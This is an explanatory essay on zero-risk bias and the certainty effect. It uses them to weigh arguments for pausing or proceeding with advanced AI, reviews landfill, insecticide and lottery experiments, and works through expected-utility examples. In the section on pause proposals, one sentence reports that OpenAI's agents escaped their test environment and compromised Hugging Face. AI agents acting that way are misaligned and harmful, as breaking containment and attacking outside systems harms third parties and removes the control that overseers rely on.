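# Zero-risk bias in choosing between pausing and proceeding with advanced AI

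## The choice between pausing and proceeding, and how to judge it

Zero-risk bias is the tendency to prefer eliminating one risk completely even when another option reduces total risk more. Suppose a family has money for one repair to its house. In the coming year, the old boiler has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a fire, and the wiring has a 5 in 1,000 chance. A new boiler would eliminate the first risk. For the same price, an electrician could replace the worst of the wiring and cut the second risk to 3 in 1,000. The new boiler would leave a total risk of 5 in 1,000, and the electrical work would leave 4 in 1,000. A family that buys the boiler anyway, because it likes eliminating one danger completely, shows zero-risk bias.

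The choice between pausing and proceeding with advanced AI has some of the same features and far higher stakes. Some people want to halt development of AI above a stated level of capability or computing power, either temporarily or with no set end date. Others want to proceed, with or without safety rules. The question is whether zero-risk bias, or a wider habit of giving too much weight to certainty, distorts the arguments on either side.

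### Proposals for a pause

The first pause proposal to attract wide attention was an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. It asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. The labs went on to train much stronger models, and no government imposed the moratorium. Senator Bernie Sanders's staff later copied the letter's passage calling for a pause and moratorium into the *AI Data Center Moratorium*, a bill against new data centers.

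In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute made a new demand, with no fixed end date. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that significantly outperforms humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. More than 71,000 people have signed the petition, which has no legal force. According to the institute, they include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who agree on little else in politics.

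The closest equivalent in the US Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled on 23 September 2026. The bill combines two measures that are easy to confuse, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced AI. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence broadly, as any system that matches or exceeds human capabilities across a wide range of tasks or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The pause would end once a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI systems, as Roll Call reported in *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill has not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in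 September. Sanders plans to bring it back in January, when Democrats will control both chambers, according to Gioino (2026) in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*.

Some people inside the industry want the ability to pause without committing to use it. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build tools to slow development if that becomes necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI has already paused parts of its frontier development, after its agents escaped their test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

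### Proposals for proceeding

The Trump administration regards a pause as a danger in itself. "We can't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Axios, "because the Chinese won't pause." The administration's policy is to proceed under voluntary arrangements with companies. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). A second order and an industry accord followed in September, and the vice president presented them as a way to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

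Under the accord, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external safety auditors and form internal monitoring teams by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by the end of January. The pledges are still voluntary, and the companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

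Several members of Congress want binding rules instead. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills, SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Congress has passed none of them, and SAFE is still a discussion draft. SAFE comes closest to a pause because it would let the regulator limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, and a very low limit would be hard to tell from a pause. Most of SAFE's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest weakness.

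So there are more options than pausing or proceeding. A person could oppose the six-month pause, support a ban on superintelligence and want government testing of all less capable systems. This matters when judging whether someone is biased, because a person who prefers a pause to unregulated development may no longer prefer the pause if strict rules are also an option.

### Probability, expected utility and independence

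Judging any of these options requires combining how likely its outcomes are with how good or bad they are. The standard method is to calculate the option's expected utility by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

People estimate the probability of a house fire from records of past fires. No such records exist for a catastrophe caused by advanced AI, so its probability can only be a degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly a person expects the event given the evidence. Reasonable people's numbers differ a great deal, and ordinary words hide the differences. Giella (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* that about two in three Americans in a Politico poll saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, but one respondent may take "moderate" to mean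 2% and another 40%.

The family's two repairs show how the calculation works. Imagine 1,000 equally likely ways the coming year could go, and number them. In the first the boiler starts a fire. In numbers 2 to 6 the wiring does. In the other 994 nothing burns. (This ignores the tiny chance of both fires in one year.) Give a year without a fire a value of 100 and a year with one a value of 0; the scale is arbitrary. Then:

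- New boiler: 0.995 × 100 + 0.005 × 0 = 99.5
- Electrical work: 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 0 = 99.6

The electrical work is the better choice, and the family can also work this out without multiplying anything. The electrician would prevent fires 2 and 3, and a new boiler would prevent fire 1. Whichever repair the family buys, the house burns in cases 4 to 6 and is safe in cases 7 to 1,000. The family can therefore ignore those 997 cases and simply compare preventing two fires with preventing one.

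The independence axiom permits this shortcut. Under this axiom, a part shared by two options should not affect the choice between them. More generally, a person who prefers A to B should also prefer a gamble that yields A with probability *p* and otherwise C to the same gamble with B in place of A, whatever C is. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences satisfy independence and a few other conditions will choose as if maximizing expected utility. Independence is the most disputed of these conditions, partly because people so often violate it.

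The axiom also shows what is odd about wanting to bring a risk to zero. Suppose an earlier owner had already fixed the faults behind fires 4 to 6. The wiring risk is now 2 in 1,000, and the electrician can bring it to zero. The only change is that three cases in which the house would have burned under either repair are now safe under either. A family that chose the boiler before and chooses the electrician now has switched because of three cases in which its choice makes no difference.

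The family in the original example, though, made a mistake on almost any theory of choice, not just expected utility, because it accepted a higher chance of the same harm and got nothing in return. Pausing and proceeding are harder to compare because they differ in what people stand to gain as well as in the risk. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in *Senator Sanders' Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues* (2026) that a pause would mean losing medical breakthroughs and would take the technological lead away from those who defend computer systems against attack. If that is right, a pause could lower the risk of catastrophe and still be the worse choice. Choosing between them requires judging how bad the losses are relative to each other.

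### What it takes to show a bias

A critic who calls a preference a bias has to state a standard and show that the preference departs from it, usually in the same direction across many people or choices. In the house example, the standard was the lowest chance of a fire. But if the old boiler also leaks carbon monoxide or needs an expensive inspection every year, a family that replaces it for one of those reasons hasn't shown a bias, because the two repairs now differ in more than the chance of a fire. A critic who sees only the purchase can't tell whether the family had such a reason.

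The same difficulty arises with statements about AI. In a Senate speech in early December 2026, Sanders granted that experts' fears might turn out to be misplaced, then said, "I would rather be safe than sorry," as Giella reported. His statement fits a refusal to accept any risk above zero, but it equally fits a weighing of expected losses. If a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as all the losses from a pause, then a pause that lowered the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point would prevent ten times the expected loss it caused, even with no extra weight given to certainty.

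Two AI company employees who endorsed the bill, both quoted in Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), gave reasons that may differ in how much they depend on attitude to risk. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking in a personal capacity, said that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity." Someone who believes that could want a ban without being especially averse to risk. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games." His reason may depend more on his attitude to risk, but without knowing his probabilities and values, nobody can say whether that attitude departs from expected utility.

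### Three kinds of error

An argument for or against a pause can go wrong in three ways, and only one of them is zero-risk bias.

A person can misjudge a probability. The family might believe that the wiring is much safer than it is. A supporter of the ban makes this kind of mistake by assuming that an American law would end the danger everywhere. Other countries and secret projects would still create some residual risk, which is the risk of catastrophe that remains after a measure has been taken. Bessent's remark, from the other side of the debate, may contain the same kind of mistake. The word "won't" puts the probability that China would refuse to pause at or near 1, but it is uncertain whether China would refuse, even as part of a deal.

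A person can also judge the probabilities correctly and then misweight them. The family knows all the figures and can add them up, but still gives the last 1 in 1,000 more weight than the 2 in 1,000 the electrician would remove. Zero-risk bias is an error of this kind when the person understands the figures. So is the certainty effect, in which people give certain outcomes more weight, relative to probable ones, than expected utility allows. Showing this family the two totals side by side might help, but more information about boilers would not.

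The third error is to misvalue an outcome. This is the hardest to prove, because people can value things differently without anyone being mistaken. The clearer cases involve miscounting what a pause would save or lose. Londoño counts better public services and farming technology among the things a pause would stop, but a halt to models above some threshold would still let people use existing systems and find better uses for them. Only the benefits that depend on stronger models should count as losses from a pause. A supporter of a pause makes the opposite error by counting the lives that AI might endanger but putting no value on the lives that delayed treatments might have saved.

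All three errors can produce the same choice, so neither a poll showing majority support for a pause nor a vote in Congress can distinguish them. A researcher can distinguish them in an experiment by stating the probabilities and holding the outcomes fixed.

Showing that a popular argument for a pause appeals to zero-risk bias would not show that a pause is a bad idea. The family that bought the boiler for a poor reason may still have bought the right thing. If the engineer's figure was wrong and the boiler's true risk was 4 in 1,000, the new boiler was the better repair. Exposing a bad argument removes one reason for its conclusion but does not weaken the others. Likewise, proceeding may be the right choice even if one argument for it wrongly treats a rival's behavior as settled.

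Evidence of bias can legitimately weaken appeals to numbers or authority. For example, 71,000 signatures are some evidence that the risk is serious if each signatory assessed it separately. They are much weaker evidence if most signatories would have signed anything that promised to eliminate a frightening risk. In that case, a reader should move back toward the view that the technical and political arguments support on their own.

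## Zero-risk bias in experiments

Zero-risk bias has a weak form and a strong form. In the weak form, a person uses the elimination of a risk to break a tie between equally safe options. Suppose the electrician could cut the family's wiring risk only from 5 in 1,000 to 4 in 1,000. Repairing either the wiring or the boiler would then leave a total risk of 5 in 1,000. A family that picked the boiler because its risk would go to zero would give up no safety, and a person who maximizes expected utility can break ties in any way. In the strong form, a person eliminates one risk even though another option would leave a lower total risk, as the family did in the original example. Strictly, only the strong form is a bias, but experimenters have measured both under the same name.

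### Two cities and one clean-up budget

Baron, Gowda and Kunreuther (1993), in *Attitudes toward managing hazardous waste*, tested both forms by mailing a questionnaire to people involved in American waste policy. It described two cities with leaking landfills. The leak would cause 8 cases of cancer a year in the larger city, which had 2 million people, and 4 in the smaller city, which had 1 million. Funds were limited, and respondents had to rank three cleanup plans. For half of the respondents, all three plans prevented 6 cases a year. For the other half, the plan that completely cleaned up the smaller city prevented only 5.

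| Plan | Larger city, cases a year | Smaller city, cases a year | Cases prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean up both landfills partly | 8 to 4 | 4 to 2 | 6 |
| Clean up the smaller city's landfill completely | 8 to 6 (or 8 to 7) | 4 to 0 | 6 (or 5) |
| Concentrate on the larger city | 8 to 3 | 4 to 3 | 6 |

When all the plans prevented the same number of cases, 18% of respondents ranked the complete clean-up first. When it prevented one case fewer than the others, 11% still ranked it first and 42% did not rank it last. Baron and colleagues counted that 42% as showing zero-risk bias.

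Both percentages are lower than guessing would produce. A person who ranked the plans at random would put the complete clean-up first one time in three, and first or in the middle two times in three. The 18% is well below a third, so the tied version gives no sign that zero attracted people in general. The 42% is harder to explain by guessing, because guessers would put the complete clean-up first as often as in the middle, but 11% of respondents put it first and 31% put it in the middle. At least 20% of respondents therefore put it in the middle for some reason other than guessing, and ranked it above a plan that would have prevented one more case of cancer a year.

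A liking for zero is one possible reason. Sympathy for the smaller city is another, because the plan that focuses on the larger city would leave the smaller one with three of its four cases. A concern for fairness could also have hidden some of the appeal of zero. Before any clean-up, both cities had 4 cases per million people, and only the plan to partly clean up both landfills would keep their rates equal, at 2 per million. Someone who liked zero but cared more about equal treatment would have ranked that plan first.

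Ritov, Baron and Hershey (1993), in *Framing effects in the evaluation of multiple risk reduction*, found a similar conflict between treating risks equally and eliminating one. Their subjects chose between a large cut in one risk and equal, smaller cuts in two, with the same total reduction either way. When the researchers described the cuts as improvements on the present situation, subjects preferred to cut both risks equally, unless one could be eliminated. When they described the same risks as losses compared with a world without risk, more subjects were indifferent. The weak form of the bias therefore occurs, but a change of wording can reduce it.

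Who answered the waste questionnaire also matters. Baron and colleagues got back 433 of about 2,360 questionnaires, from six groups:

| Group | Replies | Return rate |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators or their staff | 104 | 8.9% |
| Environmentalists | 94 | 34.9% |
| Retired and semi-retired judges | 89 | 44.5% |
| Chief executives of oil and chemical companies | 60 | 14.4% |
| Economists | 57 | 28.5% |
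| Experts on hazardous waste policy | 29 | 29% |

Legislators, judges and environmentalists showed the bias most often, and economists and waste experts least often. Baron and colleagues attribute the difference to professional training, which is plausible, since many of the experts had studied economics or statistics. But more than nine in ten legislators did not reply, so the survey is a poor guide to legislators as a whole.

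Baron and colleagues called their conclusions about bias tentative because a mail questionnaire can't establish why people answered as they did. In another question on the form, for example, one company had left harmless waste at one site, and a bankrupt company had left dangerous waste at another. Cleaning up either site would cost the same. About 51% of respondents preferred to make the surviving company clean up its own harmless waste rather than the bankrupt company's dangerous waste. They may have cared more about who was to blame than about how much harm the money would prevent.

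### What people pay for the last step to zero

Asking people what they would pay gives a finer measure than asking them to rank plans. For *An Investigation of the Rationality of Consumer Valuations of Multiple Health Risks* (Viscusi, Magat and Huber, 1987), professional interviewers questioned about 1,500 shoppers at a mall and a hardware store in Greensboro, North Carolina. 785 shoppers considered an insecticide at $10 a bottle, and 734 considered a toilet bowl cleaner at $2. The products were fictitious but had realistic labels. Each caused two kinds of injury, such as inhalation poisoning and skin poisoning, at a rate of 15 of each kind per 10,000 bottles.

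The interviewers asked how much more a shopper would pay for a safer version that cut both rates by 5, by 10 or by the full 15. Subtracting one average answer from the next gives the value of each successive step, in dollars per bottle:

| Product and buyers | From 15 to 10 | From 10 to 5 | From 5 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecticide, no young children | 1.04 | 0.34 | 2.41 |
| Insecticide, young children | 1.84 | 0.54 | 5.71 |
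| Toilet bowl cleaner, no young children | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.83 |
| Toilet bowl cleaner, young children | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.99 |

Under expected utility, each step should be worth slightly less than the one before it, partly because a buyer who has already paid for some safety has less money left. The middle step was worth less than the first, which fits the direction of that prediction, but in every group the last step was worth at least four times as much as the middle one. Viscusi and colleagues used the term "certainty premium" for the extra amount people pay for a risk reduction because it brings the risk to zero. The evidence is weakest for buyers of the cleaner who had young children, for whom the last step was worth no more than the first.

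Depending on the group, between 59% and 75% of shoppers valued the last step more than the middle one, and no more than 11% valued it less, so the averages don't come from a few very high answers.

The same interviews also contain evidence of the strong form. The interviewers asked what shoppers would pay to eliminate one kind of injury and leave the other at 15. Insecticide buyers without young children would pay $2.05 to eliminate inhalation poisonings, or $1.85 to eliminate skin poisonings. They would pay only $1.37 for a version that cut both kinds by 10, even though it would prevent 20 injuries instead of 15.

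Differences in how bad the injuries are can't explain this. Suppose a buyer puts a constant value on avoiding each kind of injury and fears skin poisoning less than the other kind. Preventing 10 of each is then worth at least as much as preventing 20 skin poisonings, and so at least a third more than preventing 15. In three of the four groups, buyers on average valued preventing the 15 more, though the gap was only a few cents for buyers of the cleaner without young children. Buyers of the cleaner with young children answered much as a buyer with constant values would.

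These shoppers priced each version separately and never had to choose between preventing 15 injuries and preventing 20. Some might have corrected themselves if they had seen the two side by side. The order of the questions may also have affected their answers. In the published design, complete elimination comes before the partial cuts, and a half-safe insecticide may look like poor value right after a perfectly safe one.

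Viscusi and colleagues then tested whether shoppers would pay a further premium for a product with no risk at all. If shoppers were paying for peace of mind, they should have paid more to eliminate both injuries together than the sum of what they would pay to eliminate each, because only then could they stop worrying about the product. But the two amounts showed no statistically significant difference in any group. Insecticide buyers without young children, for example, would pay $3.78 to eliminate both injuries together and a total of $3.90 to eliminate them separately. Viscusi and colleagues concluded that the premium probably came from how people judge each particular risk, for instance by overestimating small probabilities.

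If that is right, the size of the premium depends on how someone divides up the risks. Eliminating inhalation poisoning would earn a premium if the label listed it separately, but would count only as a reduction if the label gave a single figure for all poisonings. Ritov and colleagues also found that people put a particularly high value on bringing a risk to zero, but their subjects were even more inclined to do so when another risk would go to zero as well.

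In one comparison by Ritov and colleagues, people would pay about 1.5 times as much to eliminate one of two risks as to reduce both, though both options left the same total risk. A summary by Elisabeth Schneider and four co-authors in Leplow's journal issue *Applied Psychological Measurement* (2017) gives that figure. Ritov and colleagues also found that people valued eliminating a risk less if its source remained, so people respond to more than the size of the remaining risk. For example, a town might pay less for a filter that removes all of a chemical from its tap water if the leaking landfill stays where it is.

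### Refusing small added risks

Shoppers in the Greensboro interviews gave their most lopsided answers when the risk went up. The interviewers described a version with 16 injuries of each kind per 10,000 bottles instead of 15, and asked how large a discount would make it acceptable. Depending on the group, between 61.5% and 77.2% of shoppers said they wouldn't buy it at any discount. In a trial run with an increase of 5 per 10,000, almost everyone refused. The interviewers asked shoppers who turned down even a free bottle how much they would have to be paid to use it, and most still named no sum.

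Insecticide buyers with young children would pay about $0.37 for each injury pair eliminated per 10,000 bottles. Those who named a price for accepting one more injury pair wanted $3.19, almost nine times as much. Under expected utility theory, the two amounts should be nearly equal for changes in risk this small.

This refusal differs from zero-risk bias because the shoppers were not offered a risk of zero. They already used products of this type, and the interviewers told them to assume a current risk of 15 in 10,000. They resisted any increase from that level, which served as their reference point, the state against which a person judges outcomes as gains or losses. A person can therefore reject a new danger of 1 in 10,000 while living with much larger existing dangers and feeling no urge to eliminate them.

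Some of the refusals may have been sensible. A shopper who hears that a spray has become more dangerous can buy another brand, and may suspect that the manufacturer will let safety slip again. Parents may also have found it unacceptable to name a price for extra child poisonings. The answers are still useful, but an interviewee's refusal to buy at any discount is weaker evidence than a refusal by someone who would have to go without.

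### How often people choose zero, and whether they do it again

Schneider and colleagues report that estimates of how common the preference is range from 11% in the landfill survey to around 89% among the Greensboro shoppers, but the two figures measure different things. The 11% are people who ranked an inferior plan first. The 89% seems to include everyone who valued the last step at least as much as the middle one. Up to 31% of shoppers in a group valued the two steps equally, and some of them may have offered nothing for either.

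To test how much the task itself matters, Schneider and colleagues ran four studies, mostly with students at universities in Bavaria. In the first, 121 students each received a piece of candy and drew one ball from each of two pots. They lost the candy if either ball was a losing one and doubled it otherwise. Losing balls made up 5% of one pot and 20% or 30% of the other. Before drawing, students could either remove all the losing balls from the safer pot, which left a 20% or 30% chance of losing, or cut the share in the riskier pot to 5%, which left a chance of slightly under 10%. Only 14.0% chose to remove all the losing balls from the safer pot.

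The same students then read a problem about an employer who might transfer them away from their family and friends. They faced a 5% chance of a transfer to one site and a 20% or 30% chance of a transfer to another, and again they could eliminate the smaller risk or cut the larger one to 5%. This time 47.1% chose to eliminate the smaller risk.

Students who chose zero in one task were not significantly more likely to choose it in the other. Of the 17 who chose zero with the pots, 11 (65%) also chose it in the transfer problem, compared with 46 of the 104 (44%) who hadn't. Chance could easily produce this difference with so few people (p = 0.12), and it corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.14. The study was large enough to detect a correlation of 0.3 reliably, but could have missed a weaker one. Two more of the studies compared people's choices across tasks, and neither found a significant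 relation. So there is little evidence that some people consistently prefer zero, though a slight individual tendency remains possible.

The 47.1% is also somewhat suspect, because people choosing at random would pick zero half the time. Hurried participants may have compared only the final figures of 5% and 0% and overlooked that the other risk would remain unchanged. In that case, they would have misjudged the probability of a transfer rather than given it the wrong weight.

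In the second study, 40 other students read a description of the pots instead of drawing from them, and 37.5% chose zero. Schneider and colleagues suggest that a task on paper is more abstract and harder to picture, so people fall back on the simple rule of choosing zero. But they did not measure how abstractly the students were thinking, and the two studies differed in other ways. Students in the second study had no candy to lose, and most of them studied mathematics, engineering or natural sciences, whereas most students in the first studied social or educational sciences.

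The third study allows a better comparison because Schneider and colleagues randomly assigned its 115 participants (89 students and 26 businesspeople) to a social, financial or health problem. Of those given the social problem, 40.0% chose zero, compared with 33.3% for the financial problem and 10.7% for the health problem.

The same participants also had to distribute 10 losing balls between two pots that each held 50 winning ones. Schneider and colleagues counted the 31.3% who put all the losing balls in one pot as choosing zero. But this choice gave the best chance of drawing two winners, at 50/60, or 83.3%. Half of the participants put five losing balls in each pot, which gave a slightly lower chance of 50/55 × 50/55, or 82.6%.

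In the fourth study, 50 students imagined arriving at a car accident with limited time and dressings. One victim was badly injured and had a 30% risk of dying, which the student's full attention would cut to 5%. The other had a 5% risk, which full attention would cut to zero. Only two students (4.0%) gave their full attention to the less injured victim. On average, students gave about 70% of their attention to the badly injured victim and 30% to the other, and many mentioned fairness. If each share of attention brings a proportional benefit, that split leaves an expected 0.16 deaths, compared with 0.10 if the badly injured victim gets full attention. So most of these students departed from the option that saves the most lives, but they did so to treat both victims fairly and hardly ever to reduce one victim's risk to zero.

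These studies used new tasks rather than repeating the landfill survey or the Greensboro interviews, so they don't establish whether the original percentages would hold up. They do show that any single percentage for zero-risk bias depends mostly on the task used to measure it.

### Thinking in proportions

A preference for zero could be the extreme case of a more general habit. People often judge a reduction by the proportion of a risk it removes and pay too little attention to the number of people it saves. Going from 4 cases to 0 removes 100% of a risk, while going from 8 to 3 removes only 62.5% but saves one more person. Someone who thinks this way would prefer zero only because it gives the largest possible percentage.

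The two accounts make different predictions, which the older experiments can roughly test. In the version of the landfill survey where the complete clean-up prevented only 5 cases, it removed 12.5% of the larger city's cases and 100% of the smaller city's, an average of about 56%. Partly cleaning up both landfills removed 50% of the cases in each city, and concentrating on the larger city removed 62.5% of its cases and 25% of the smaller city's, an average of about 44%. A person who averaged the percentages would have ranked the complete clean-up first, but only 11% did so. Most of the 42% therefore can't have been simply averaging, though proportions may still have influenced them in a less exact way.

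Proportional thinking explains the Greensboro prices poorly. The interviewers described all three safer versions against the same starting rate of 15, so the versions removed a third, two-thirds and all of each risk. A shopper who paid in proportion to the risk removed would have valued each step of 5 equally, at roughly $1.26 for insecticide buyers without young children. Measuring each step against the remaining risk doesn't help either. The middle step would then remove half of the remaining risk and should be worth more than the first, but it was worth about a third as much. Reaching zero seems to have raised the price by more than the large percentage reduction can explain.

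People may also prefer zero because it is easier to understand. Raue and Schneider, in a 2019 chapter on perceived safety, describe choosing zero risk as a rule of thumb that spares people from weighing statistics. Comparing 16 in 10,000 with 11 in 10,000 takes effort, and most people have no feeling for either number, but everyone knows what "no poisonings" means. If this explanation is right, the preference should weaken when people are shown the totals. Baron and colleagues gave the number of cases in each city before and after each plan but not the totals, so some respondents may never have added them up.

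Which account is right matters for arguments about AI. A person who thinks in proportions would be nearly as impressed by a policy that removed 95% of the risk from AI as by one that removed all of it. A person attracted by zero itself would find the first policy much less appealing, because 5% of the risk would remain.

### From insecticide to catastrophe

The experiments dealt with a $10 bottle of insecticide, a piece of candy and imaginary landfills. Only the candy task gave participants something real to gain or lose, and it produced one of the lowest rates of choosing zero. This doesn't show that the bias disappears when something real is at stake, since the balls and pots may have made the task easier to understand. But it would also be rash to assume that the bias grows with the stakes, because students chose zero much less often when the problem concerned health than when it concerned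 a job transfer, and hardly ever when a life was in immediate danger.

The researchers also supplied the probabilities, held the cost of the options equal and guaranteed that the zero-risk option would eliminate the risk. None of these conditions holds for a pause in AI development, and the lack of a guaranteed zero could even make a pause less appealing. Computer chips, published research and existing models would remain after a halt to training. If people value eliminating a risk less when its source survives, they should place a smaller premium on a pause than on a policy that seemed to remove the source as well.

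People's refusal to accept small added risks may be more relevant to the debate over pausing AI than their preference for eliminating a risk entirely. Many people see advanced AI as a new danger added to those they already face, much as the Greensboro shoppers saw the sixteenth injury. If they react the same way, they will reject even a very small probability of catastrophe whatever the benefits, and telling them that a pause leaves some risk will not change their minds. But the shoppers could avoid the added risk by not buying the bottle, while a country that pauses may still face the risk from AI that others build.

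These results cannot show whether a particular person is biased. Choices in one task barely predicted choices in the next, so if a senator had preferred the complete clean-up of a landfill in 1993, that would be weak evidence of how the same senator would judge a ban on superintelligence. The experiments do support the hypothesis that, within a group, some people who favor a ban would favor it less if it promised almost complete safety instead of complete safety.

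A survey could test that hypothesis directly by asking people to suppose that AI carries a 2% chance of catastrophe and engineered pandemics a 6% chance, and then offering two policies at the same cost. One would eliminate the risk from AI, and the other would halve the risk from pandemics, which is the larger absolute reduction. Half the respondents would see a version in which the AI policy left a risk of 0.1%. If support for the AI policy dropped sharply in that version, people would be responding to zero itself. If support barely changed, a particular fear of AI or a habit of judging reductions by proportion would be the better explanation, and swapping the labels on the two risks would help distinguish these explanations.

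## The certainty effect and conditional certainty

The certainty effect concerns options whose whole outcome is certain, such as a guaranteed payment or an unavoidable loss. The family that replaced its boiler eliminated one risk, but its outcome was still uncertain because the wiring could start a fire. The certainty effect can arise where nobody is eliminating a risk. It can count against an option, because people give extra weight to certain losses as well as certain gains, whereas zero-risk bias always favors the option that eliminates a risk.

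Conditional certainty can trigger the certainty effect when a person considers only part of a decision. If the family thinks about the boiler and forgets the wiring, a new boiler seems to guarantee safety, and the certainty effect can then make it attractive.

### Sure gains and sure losses

Kahneman and Tversky named the certainty effect in *Prospect Theory* (1979), after giving imaginary choices to students and university faculty, mostly in Israel. In one problem, 95 people chose between a sure 3,000 Israeli pounds and an 80% chance of 4,000. A typical family earned about 3,000 pounds a month. The gamble paid more on average (3,200), but 80% of people took the sure 3,000. In a second problem, the options were a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, and 65% chose the 20% chance of 4,000.

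Either answer is reasonable by itself. A cautious person might want the sure 3,000, and a bolder one might want the chance of 4,000. But nobody who maximizes expected utility can strictly prefer both. Give winning nothing a utility of 0, and write *u* for the utility of a prize:

- Preferring the sure 3,000 means that *u*(3,000) > 0.80 × *u*(4,000).
- Preferring the 20% chance of 4,000 means that 0.20 × *u*(4,000) > 0.25 × *u*(3,000). Dividing both sides by 0.25 gives 0.80 × *u*(4,000) > *u*(3,000).

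These choices contradict each other however much the person values each prize. They also directly violate the independence axiom. A 25% chance of 3,000 is a 25% chance of getting the sure 3,000, and a 20% chance of 4,000 is a 25% chance of playing the 80% gamble. The second problem is therefore the first with a 75% chance of nothing added to both options. Under the axiom, that addition should not change anyone's choice.

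Another pair of choices, which Kahneman and Tversky adapted from the French economist Maurice Allais, shows the appeal of zero risk more directly. Of 72 people, 82% preferred 2,400 for sure to a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Kahneman and Tversky then removed a 66% chance of 2,400 from both options, leaving a 34% chance of 2,400 and a 33% chance of 2,500. This time, 83% preferred the chance of 2,500. In both problems, choosing the option with a chance of 2,500 raised the risk of getting nothing by one percentage point, but people minded the rise from 0% to 1% much more than the rise from 66% to 67%.

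A similar reversal occurs when neither option is certain, so certainty is not the whole explanation. Most people (86%) preferred a 90% chance of 3,000 to a 45% chance of 6,000, but 73% preferred a 0.1% chance of 6,000 to a 0.2% chance of 3,000. Prospect theory explains both reversals with decision weights that differ from the stated probabilities.

The results for losses were nearly the mirror image of those for gains:

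| Smaller amount | Larger amount | Chose the smaller amount |
|---|---|---|
| Win 3,000 for sure | 80% chance of winning 4,000 | 80% |
| 25% chance of winning 3,000 | 20% chance of winning 4,000 | 35% |
| Lose 3,000 for sure | 80% chance of losing 4,000 | 8% |
| 25% chance of losing 3,000 | 20% chance of losing 4,000 | 58% |

To avoid a sure loss of 3,000, 92% of people accepted a gamble that would cost them 3,200 on average. When neither loss was certain, 58% chose the smaller loss, up from 8% when it was certain. The 58% is not statistically different from an even split, but the increase from 8% is far too large to be chance.

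Kahneman and Tversky concluded that certainty makes gains more attractive and losses more painful, rather than being desirable in general. If people simply liked certainty, they would have accepted the sure loss, which was more predictable and smaller on average.

The pattern for losses also appears when lives are at stake. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked people about an epidemic. Most thought a sure loss of 75 lives was worse than an 80% chance of losing 100, but they preferred a 10% chance of losing 75 lives to an 8% chance of losing 100.

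The certainty effect can favor either pausing or proceeding with AI development. It would push someone toward proceeding if they saw delayed medical treatments as a sure loss and an AI catastrophe as only a possible one.

### Insurance that might not pay

Insurance replaces a possible large loss with a certain small one, so people's insurance choices show what they will give up for a guarantee. Kahneman and Tversky asked 95 Stanford students to imagine insurance against fire or theft that was only just worth its price. The imagined company then offered a cheaper policy called probabilistic insurance, for which the customer would pay half the premium. If damage occurred, there was a 50% chance that the customer would pay the other half and the company would cover everything, and a 50% chance that the company would refund the payment and the customer would bear the loss. Eighty percent of the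 students rejected this policy.

Surprisingly, anyone who is risk averse in the usual sense should have bought it. Let *p* be the probability of damage. Give a utility of 1 to losing nothing and 0 to suffering the uninsured loss. If full insurance is only just worth its price, then having paid the full premium must have a utility of 1 − *p*, the same as going without insurance. Let *h* be the utility of having paid half the premium. The cheaper policy can turn out in three ways:

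| Outcome | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| No damage | 1 − *p* | *h* |
| Damage, covered | *p*/2 | 1 − *p* |
| Damage, not covered | *p*/2 | 0 |

The policy's expected utility is (1 − *p*)(*h* + *p*/2), which is greater than 1 − *p* whenever *h* is greater than 1 − *p*/2, the midpoint between the utility of paying nothing and the utility of paying the full premium. For a risk-averse person, each dollar lost lowers utility by more than the one before, so paying half the premium lowers it by less than half as much as paying all of it. This puts *h* above the midpoint and makes the policy worth buying.

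The students evidently thought halving a risk was worth less than half as much as eliminating it. The Greensboro shoppers were willing to pay a lot to remove the last of a risk, which fits the same pattern. But the policy was unusual, since few insurers refund a premium when they refuse a claim, and a yes-or-no answer does not measure how strongly people disliked it.

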